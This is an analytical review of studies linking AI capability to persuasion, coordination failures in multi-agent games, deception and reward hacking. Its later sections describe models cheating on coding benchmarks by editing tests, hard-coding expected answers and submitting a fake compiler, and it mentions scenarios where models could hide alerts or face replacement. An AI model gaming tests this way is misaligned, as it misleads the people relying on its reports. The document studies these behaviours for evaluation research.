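In three studies, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

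The researchers post-trained open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, each on the same 100,000 example conversations. Pretraining compute for these models ranged from about 7 × 10^21 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The researchers compared them with models that their own developers had post-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims in the conversations from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

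The table shows the estimated change for each tenfold increase in compute, with 95% intervals:

| Models | Persuasion, in points | Accuracy of claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same post-training, by the researchers | +1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | +3.91 (1.84 to 5.83) |
| Different post-training, by developers | +0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | −2.68 (−8.36 to 3.01) |
| All models | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | +3.43 (0.62 to 6.12) |

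When post-training was held constant, models trained with more compute were more persuasive and more accurate. Neither trend was clear among models post-trained by their developers. A researcher who tested only these commercial models could have concluded that compute has no effect on persuasion, or even that it makes models less accurate.

The training compute of the developers' models is also harder to determine. Hackenburg and colleagues took most of their compute figures from Epoch AI's estimates. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied the estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested a tenfold increase. Errors in these estimates could explain part of the flat trend, as could the differences in post-training and the narrower range of compute.

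The effect of post-training is easier to see in models with the same compute. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be equal in scale. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, about twice the gain predicted from a tenfold increase in compute. But the share of its claims rated accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI does not disclose what changed between the versions.

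The experiment included two versions of the same base model, Qwen1.5-72B, one post-trained by the researchers and the other by the developer. The average accuracy of claims was 73.3 for the researchers' version and 78.1 for the developer's. This difference of nearly 5 points is larger than the average effect of ten times more compute. Post-training can therefore change a model's accuracy without any change in pretraining compute.

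The average effect on accuracy also combines a steep rise at lower compute with a much slower one at higher compute. From the smallest Qwen model to the one with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 47.3 to 67.1, or about 14 points per tenfold increase in compute. From the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the one with 405 billion, it rose from 69.3 to 73.3, or about 2.4 points per tenfold increase. Using the average of 3.91 points to predict the accuracy of future models would probably overestimate it.

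Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. In the two Llama models tested, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

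The reply-selection method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's persuasion from about 6 to 9 points, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. The trend predicts about the same gain from a fiftyfold increase in compute. The researchers conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, the replies were selected by a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The Llama model's training compute, about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, is less than a tenth of the European threshold and doesn't reflect the use of GPT-4o or the resulting gain in persuasion.

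Persuasion in these experiments is a capability, not a propensity, because the models were following instructions. Inaccurate claims are closer to misbehavior, but they could come from ignorance or carelessness as well as deception. They also do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When told to use fabricated information, the largest Llama model made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better.

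### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

A principal component analysis normally needs a result for every model on every benchmark. Such a table is hard to assemble over several years, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once most models do well on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, handle the gaps by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

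score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the standard formula from test theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. If α = 2 and D = 2, a model with C = 2 should score 50%, and one with C = 3 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark with D = 3 and the same slope, they should score 12% and 50%. Two models evaluated on different benchmarks can therefore be compared if enough other models were evaluated on both.

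Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to continuously updated data, which by June 2026 covered 41 benchmarks chosen by Epoch AI. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an index value, which can change when new data are added even if the model's own results stay the same.

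The index agrees well with some other measures. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.934 with the ratings of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software problems and worse on one that uses images. A general index may therefore rank models in the wrong order for a form of misbehavior that requires programming skill. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Developers can still inflate any of these scores by training for particular benchmarks.

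METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks so that METR can estimate how long each one takes a human expert. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

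GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. GPT-5 does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

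The time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value, but it covers a narrower set of skills. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The measure has also become less reliable as models have improved. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in the analysis lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A study that compares the newest models by time horizon may therefore be unable to rank them.

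In studies of cheating, the time horizon has the additional problem that, as a proxy for capability, it depends partly on cheating itself. METR checks its runs for reward hacking and has people review the suspicious ones, which can change their scores. A model that cheats often will look less capable if runs that passed by cheating count as failures, and more capable if they count as successes.

Both measures rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 corresponds to a time horizon about 26 times as long.

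### Behavioral studies that use these measures

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute used both measures in *Propensity Inference*, a study of how a model's situation affects its behavior. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated situations where the models could act against their users' wishes. In one, a model working as a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. They varied 12 features of these situations and collected 628,653 runs. Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and those of people. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

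Järviniemi and colleagues divided the models into four capability groups, mainly by time horizon, and also ran an analysis with Epoch's index. For models that METR had not measured, they used release dates and the results of other models from the same company. They found no clear trend with capability in how strongly strategic features affected behavior. More capable models did react more to a goal conflict, but the effect was especially large in the newest Claude models and may have a harmless explanation. In one situation, these models delayed sending a requested email so the user could clarify the request first.

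The capability groups also differ in which companies' models they contain. All three Llama models are in the lowest group, all three Gemini models are in the second, and seven of the eight Claude models are in the top two. A comparison between the second and third groups is therefore partly a comparison between Google and Anthropic. This matters for at least one result, because extra irrelevant text made misbehavior more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that this effect varies with model family, not capability.

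*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) used Epoch's index to study forecasting performance rather than misbehavior. In one setting, models with higher index values made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.42 overall and −0.56 in a subset of models with reasoning turned on. The paper warns that index values vary with release date, architecture and training on human preferences, so a correlation across model families can't identify which of these is responsible.

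Using a capability score for the relevant task does not remove this problem. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often AI agents deceived users under neutral conditions and when the situation encouraged deception. When deception was encouraged, more capable models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools, but had a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates of deception despite different capability scores, while Claude models deceived more than GPT models with similar coding ability. In these comparisons, a model's developer was a better predictor of deception than its capability score.

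## Product tier and added components in groups of agents

Some studies of capability compare a company's cheaper products with its more expensive ones, or a simple system with one that has extra components, without measuring capability itself. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, compared product tiers. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, added components to groups of small models. Both papers conclude that smarter agents can be worse at sharing a limited resource.

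Their experiments use the same game. In each round, N agents decide separately whether to request one unit of a resource, such as electricity or network bandwidth, and the system can supply C units. If more than C agents make a request, the system overloads. An agent that makes a request loses a point if the system overloads and gains one otherwise. The scoring is reversed for an agent that holds back. Economists know this as the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded.

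### What random choices would do

Both papers use a baseline in which each agent makes a request with probability C/N, so expected demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, that probability is 1/2. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, four have three requests and one has four, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

This baseline suits an operator who wants few overloads and little waste, but Mori and Johnson told their agents to maximize their own points. Suppose the other three agents flip coins. A request then pays off if at most one of them also makes a request, which has a probability of 4/8. Holding back pays off only if all three make requests, which has a probability of 1/8. A selfish agent should therefore make a request. If every agent does so with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

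(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This gives p ≈ 0.65, and the system then overloads in about 57% of rounds. Agents that play sensibly in their own interest can therefore overload the system almost twice as often as the baseline does. A high rate of requests here may be competent play, unlike o3's bargaining over information that it could have shared without losing anything.

### Larger and smaller products

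With four agents and two units, Mori and Johnson found that larger products overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. These were the products:

| Developer | Smaller product | Larger product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of the three companies publishes parameter counts for these models, so "large" and "small" refer to product tiers. The tiers also mix generations. Google's two models belong to the same generation, but Anthropic released its two about 18 months apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as small, although it is a year newer than GPT-4 Turbo and probably more capable. Because the researchers pooled results across the three developers, a reader can't tell whether overload was higher in the larger product of each pair.

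The abstract states that "the more capable AI-agents actually increase the rate of systemic failure". The paper later warns that the comparison may be confounded, because its 43 runs also varied the personality prompts and the method of randomization. It gives no confidence intervals.

The personality prompts could matter a great deal. Each agent received one of six, five of which described a character, such as a cautious person who avoids crowds. In some runs, three agents with the same personality shared one unit:

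| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

All of these runs used the larger products, so product tier can't explain the spread of 64 percentage points. The gap between tiers was only 18.7 points. If the overall overload rate were a simple average across runs, replacing cautious agents with optimistic ones in three runs out of ten would produce that gap. The spread might be different with four agents and two units, but the prompts would still matter unless it were much smaller.

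Randomization could have a similar effect. In some runs, software reversed each agent's final decision with a probability of 15%, while in others the only randomness came from the model's text generation. If four agents each independently intend to make a request 80% of the time, they overload a two-unit system in 82% of rounds without reversals. With reversals, each agent makes a request 71% of the time, and the overload rate falls to 67%. A difference in how often the two tiers had reversals could therefore account for most of the gap.

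Another result casts doubt on the 72.5% figure. Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three clusters by behavior. Of the 20 agents in four-agent runs with larger products, 19 were in a cluster whose members took part in overloads in an average of only 20.6% of rounds. But every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that agents take part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds on average. Even if the cluster's other 23 members never took part in an overload, the average for these 19 could be no more than about 46%. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

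Release date is an equally loose proxy for capability. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had six models write strategies for social dilemmas as computer programs, then ran the programs in groups of up to 256. Willis, Zhao and colleagues report that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes when the agents put individual gain first. However, the newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) came from different developers than the older ones (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). Mistral 7B also wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt asked it to exploit others or to help the group, so its groups may have done better partly because it did not follow the instruction to exploit.

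### A ladder of added components

Johnson used much smaller models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Seven agents shared a resource with a capacity of one to six units. Johnson compared five kinds of group, which the paper presents as a ladder of increasing sophistication:

| Step | Group | What determines each agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical agents | A coin flip with probability C/N |
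| 2 | Identical agents that learn | A shared forecast, and a disposition that changes with rewards |
| 3 | Different models | Each model's own forecast of demand |
| 4 | Different models that learn | The forecast, and a disposition that changes with rewards |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups | The same, plus information about other agents' groups |

The language models only make forecasts. In steps 3 to 5, each model reads a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next number. The model never learns the capacity. Separate code adds up the probabilities of all numbers from 0 to C, which gives the forecast probability f that the system will cope. The agent then makes a request with probability

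d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. If f is 0.8, the first makes a request 80% of the time and the second 20%.

This ladder does not measure individual intelligence. The same models appear in steps 3, 4 and 5, and their parameters never change. The ladder changes the variety of models and adds a simple rule for adjusting d and a layer of code that sorts agents into groups. Step 1 is the simplest, but its request rate always matches the capacity, an advantage the higher steps aren't guaranteed to have.

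When the resource was scarce, step 1 had the fewest overloads and step 2 the most. When it was plentiful, steps 4 and 5 had almost none. The order reversed near C/N = 0.5.

Johnson attributes the reversal to the groups that form. Followers and contrarians typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over, and a group of three fits within a capacity of four but not two. A simpler explanation starts from the dispositions, which are initially spaced evenly between 0 and 1 and so average 0.5. If all the forecasts equal f, the average chance of a request is 0.5f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5, whatever the forecast or capacity. Expected demand is then 3.5 units, which is also within a capacity of four but not two. Johnson reports that demand stayed at about 3 to 4.

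Seven fair coins are enough to produce the same reversal. This table gives the calculated chance of overload for seven independent agents:

| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with probability C/7 | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| Request with probability 1/2 | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to a capacity of three and better at four or more, so the order changes near C/N = 0.5. At a capacity of one, they overload the system 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured for step 5. Most of the reversal therefore seems to come from demand that does not adjust to capacity.

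The groups did have an effect of their own. In a version with 15 agents, adding group formation lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. This comparison is well controlled because steps 4 and 5 used the same random starting conditions, but it tests a rule for forming groups rather than the agents' capability.

Johnson cites the comparison of product tiers as evidence about more capable models. That comparison used two units for four agents, a ratio of 0.5. The ladder's steps perform about equally at this ratio, so the ladder does not explain why larger products did worse in that comparison.

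### Do capable models make the same choices?

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents fail because they reason alike. If all of them see the same recent history and find the same pattern in it, they will make requests together and hold back together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices, and p the probability that an agent makes a request. The variance of total demand is

N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

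The last factor grows with the number of agents, so a weak correlation can matter a lot in a large group. Suppose 100 agents each make a request half the time and share 60 units. If they choose independently, the system overloads in about 2% of rounds. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and the overload rate is about 26%, by a normal approximation.

But correlation can't fully explain the 72.5% overload rate. Each overload needs at least three requests, so average demand was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2 requests, which is above the capacity of two. The larger products made too many requests, regardless of how well they avoided one another. Independent agents would produce the two observed rates if the smaller products made requests about 64% of the time and the larger ones about 74%.

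Mori and Johnson also measured how correlated the agents' choices were. On their scale, three agents score 1 if their choices are perfectly correlated and 3 if they are uncorrelated. The groups with identical personalities scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group of coin flippers scored 2.80. They rightly caution that a high score does not mean useful diversity, because three optimists who nearly always make requests behave almost identically. But the optimists' high average number of requests would cause overloads even if their choices were uncorrelated.

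Other studies provide better support for the mechanism. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and true value could explain, then measured how similar the rest was between models. Across the 21 pairs of models, similarity rose with the pair's average capability. This held whether the proxy for capability was Chatbot Arena ratings or scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Having the same developer made no significant difference to similarity.

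The 21 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower the correlation even if their underlying tendencies were just as similar. Similar choices are not always harmful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, the average pricing error at full participation was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

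Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran a cleaner comparison of product tiers. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Flash-Lite, from the same family, and gave all agents the same prompt. Each round, eleven agents chose between two sides, and those on the less popular side gained a point while the others lost one. Eleven copies of Flash-Lite lost an average of 0.26 points each per round, about what they would have lost by flipping coins. Eleven copies of Pro lost 0.40. The correlation between agents' choices was 0.16 for Pro and 0.00 for Flash-Lite.

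This result fits the idea that copies of a stronger model act more predictably and so interfere with each other. But it comes from only two runs with Pro and three with Flash-Lite. Chong and colleagues attribute the loss to the agents sharing one model rather than to the model's strength, and propose checking this by testing a group of mid-tier agents.

Some evidence also goes against a simple link between capability and similarity. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models tasks such as naming any city, and offered a reward only if another copy of the same model gave a different answer. The copies still agreed 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for people. However, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only 12% of the time and copies of the reasoning model o4-mini 14%, while the rate was 42% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39% for GPT-4o.

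*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in one-round games between copies of a model. In games where the players had to choose different actions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well, while several smaller open models came close to the worst possible result. Among the open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, size did not predict performance.

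Capable models may therefore be more alike by default but better at differing when they know they need to. Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that it was playing a copy of itself, while Mori and Johnson did not tell their agents that the other participants were language models.

### One warning on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows most clearly that similar agents can crowd a resource. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. If n of the N drivers take a road, a trip on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

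When a daily broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the other road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26. Few switched, and the pattern lasted throughout the experiment, up to 100 rounds.

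Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed near an even split between the roads, and their trips averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the tip and others went against it, so their choices balanced out. Almost all the agents went against it. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80.

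This experiment supports the mechanism much better than the comparison of product tiers does. Every driver has to take one road or the other, so too much total demand can't explain the crowding. The model also stays the same and only the broadcast changes, but that means the result is not about capability. The same 50 copies, just as similar to one another, shared the roads well when they received the tip without the warning.

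Ezaki and colleagues also varied the reasoning setting and tested a newer OpenAI model. These are average trip times in minutes:

| Model and reasoning setting | Tip only | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 92.4 | 89.5 |

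With the warning, reasoning shortened trips for GPT-5.4 mini and lengthened them for GPT-6 Luna. At medium reasoning, GPT-6 Luna crowded one road even without the warning, perhaps because it anticipated the other drivers' reactions on its own. A researcher who tested only one of these models could conclude that more reasoning shortens trips or that it lengthens them, depending on the model. The direction of the effect depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, as it does for network size in Gathering and Wolfpack.

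### An experiment that would isolate capability

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors, so they can't vary together by accident. For the resource game, it could use three models of different sizes from one family and generation, four personality prompts, and decisions with and without random reversals. Eight agents could share two, four or six units, to cover both sides of the point where Johnson's ladder reverses. Running each of the 72 combinations ten times for 50 rounds would take 288,000 model decisions, only slightly more than Ezaki and colleagues used in their main simulations and tests of reasoning combined.

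Each model would then face the same mix of prompts, capacities and reversals, so none of these could explain a difference in overload between models. The design would also show whether the effect of the model depends on the other factors, for instance whether larger models overload the system more often only when the prompt makes them optimistic.

A test against fixed opponents would show whether the larger models are better at the game, as with the networks in Gathering. To separate capability from similarity, the researchers could compare groups of identical copies with groups of different models that score equally well on this test. If only the identical copies overloaded the system, the cause would be that they share a model, and copies of a weaker model might overload it too.

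Finally, researchers could use the records of each run to test whether overloads come from correlated choices or from too many requests. They would shuffle the order of each agent's decisions separately, so that every agent makes as many requests as before but no longer at the same times as the others. If the overload rate stays the same, the agents were making too many requests. If it falls, the size of the drop shows how much of the overload came from correlated choices.

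## Why studies of reward hacking disagree about capability

Three benchmarks of reward hacking in programming disagree about whether capability makes it worse, partly because they differ in how often an honest attempt could succeed. A model that can solve a coding problem honestly has little reason to cheat on it. In the resource games, by contrast, every agent faces the same choice in every round, however capable it is.

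*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) concludes that stronger models generally cheat more. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) finds the opposite among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also reports less reward hacking in stronger models, but it measures reward hacking differently.

| Study | Tasks | Capability proxy | What counts as reward hacking |
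|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Coding tasks with no honest solution | Score on the original, solvable tasks | Passing the tests |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard contest problems, mostly solvable | Accuracy on the same problems | Writing in expected answers or tampering with the tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 programs to write from scratch | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests |

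### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs in open-source software), so that the tests contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The researchers told agents in the prompt to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, for instance by rewriting a test or writing code that detects it.

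Of the eight models tested, GPT-5 was the strongest on the original tasks. It cheated on 54.0% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The trend of stronger models cheating more did not hold among Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

Which of two models cheats more can depend on the tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated slightly more than o3 (54% against 49%). On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, under a similarly strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time. With looser prompts, both models cheated on more than 85% of those tasks.

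The cheating rate also depends on whether the agent has an acceptable way to give up. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, agents by default received feedback on each failed submission and could try again, up to ten times. When agents could also end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Gabor and colleagues write that correcting an obviously wrong test is arguably what a user would want, even if the instructions forbid it.

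### Tasks that are mostly solvable

Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and access to the files that tested their work. Nine of the problems are ambiguous because their tests reject some correct answers or contain errors. The researchers put "heuristic solutions" in a separate category. These solutions use a partial method that works for many test cases but does not solve the problem in general.

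One study compared ten models in the same agent software. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more accurate ones reward hacked less, on both ambiguous and unambiguous problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated unusually often on the unambiguous problems, and the newer Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat at all. Across all developers, reward hacking showed no clear trend over time.

In a separate experiment, they tested three companies' own coding agents. These are the results for the 145 unambiguous problems:

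| Outcome | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Reward hacking | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The order was different on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. These differences are far too small to rank the agents, but the counts show how much cheating can rise when honest work fails the tests.

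### The solve-or-cheat model

A simple model shows how both kinds of benchmark could be right. Suppose an AI system first tries to solve each task honestly and considers cheating only if it fails. Then

observed cheating = (1 − chance of solving) × chance of cheating when unable to solve

The second factor is the system's propensity to cheat. Here are two invented systems:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
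|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of cheating when unable to solve | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Observed cheating on solvable tasks | 6% | 4% |
| Observed cheating on impossible tasks | 10% | 20% |

The stronger system has twice the propensity to cheat, but it fails only a third as often, so it cheats less on the solvable tasks. Its propensity would have to be three times the weaker system's for their observed cheating rates to match. On impossible tasks, both systems always fail, so the stronger one cheats twice as often.

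The coding agents' results show the same effect. Claude Code cheated on three of the 145 unambiguous problems and Codex on one, but Claude Code failed to solve 84 of them honestly, while Codex failed on only 33. As a share of these failures, the cheating rates are 3.6% and 3.0%, so most of the apparent threefold difference disappears. Four cases are too few to establish that the two agents are equally prone to cheating. The definition of cheating matters even more than this correction. If heuristic solutions count as cheating, the shares are 39% for Claude Code and 6% for Codex.

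The model assumes that a system never cheats on a task it could solve, that every attempt to cheat succeeds, and that researchers detect every attempt. It also assumes that the system is equally likely to cheat on every task it can't solve, including impossible ones.

Zhong and colleagues found evidence against this last assumption. The easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. They suggest that on a difficult task, an agent may have to understand a lot of code even to cheat. Cheating rates on impossible versions of easy tasks may therefore overstate how often a model would cheat on the hard tasks it fails.

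Dividing by the number of failures doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the tasks a stronger model fails are usually harder. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may not cheat less, and may instead cheat on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

### Capability scores that depend on cheating

Gabor and colleagues' study measures capability by accuracy on the same problems where models can cheat. Each problem that a model solves honestly raises its accuracy and leaves it one fewer problem to cheat on. A model that honestly solves 95% of the problems can cheat on hardly more than 5%. Chance alone can also produce a negative correlation between accuracy and cheating. If two identical models take the test, the one that happens to solve more problems honestly will tend to cheat on fewer. Measuring accuracy on a different set of problems would remove this effect of chance,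 but more capable models would still have fewer problems to cheat on.

The proxy in Zhong and colleagues' study may be biased in the other direction. Their agents could also edit the tests on the original, solvable tasks, so cheating could raise the capability score, as it can with METR's time horizon. When Zhong and colleagues read some of the successful runs that an automated monitor had flagged, most involved cheating.

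*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that three open models often reached their high scores on software benchmarks by taking shortcuts, such as copying a published fix. Telling the models to write their own solutions greatly reduced the shortcuts and had little effect on their ability to solve problems. This suggests that they had often taken shortcuts on problems they could have solved, which the solve-or-cheat model rules out.

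### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues asked agents to write programs ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. The measure of reward hacking is

gap = visible score − hidden score

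Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But nearly all the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore almost the same as finding that their programs pass more hidden tests. Like the Brier score when it is used to measure calibration, the gap is a measure of behavior that depends heavily on capability.

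Some gaps between visible and hidden test scores did come from cheating. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The software that managed the agent kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the final submission did not depend on the model alone.

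Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from ordinary programming faults rather than deliberate exploits. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the model that wrote it had built each feature separately and the features could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate. When they classified the programs, deliberate exploits were rare, while problems with combining features were common, especially among weaker models.

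The same study also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a different set of tests to guide development. The compiler scored 97.8% on the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had optimized it for either. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The tests used during development contained only valid programs, so Claude had never received feedback on rejecting invalid ones.

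Even the compiler's result counts as reward hacking under a broad definition, since the compiler scored well without doing everything it was supposed to do, but it is not evidence of a propensity to cheat. A small gap is not evidence of honesty either, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Adding tests can help show whether agents left work unfinished or were unable to do it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could apparently build much of what was missing once the tests required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, which suggests that combining the features was difficult in itself. The gap also tended to be larger for longer programs, so a comparison of models depends on how hard the programs are for each model.

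### Changing the difficulty

An experiment can test the solve-or-cheat model more directly by changing a task's difficulty while keeping the AI model the same. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with three puzzles. For example, it reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and increased the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven. In each puzzle, the agent could cheat by opening a file with the solution or exploiting a bug. Across five AI models, cheating mostly rose as the puzzles became harder.

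A second experiment used the same Wordle game but made the solution file harder to find, and cheating fell. Two of the five models always opened the file when the prompt gave its location, but never opened it when they had to look for it.

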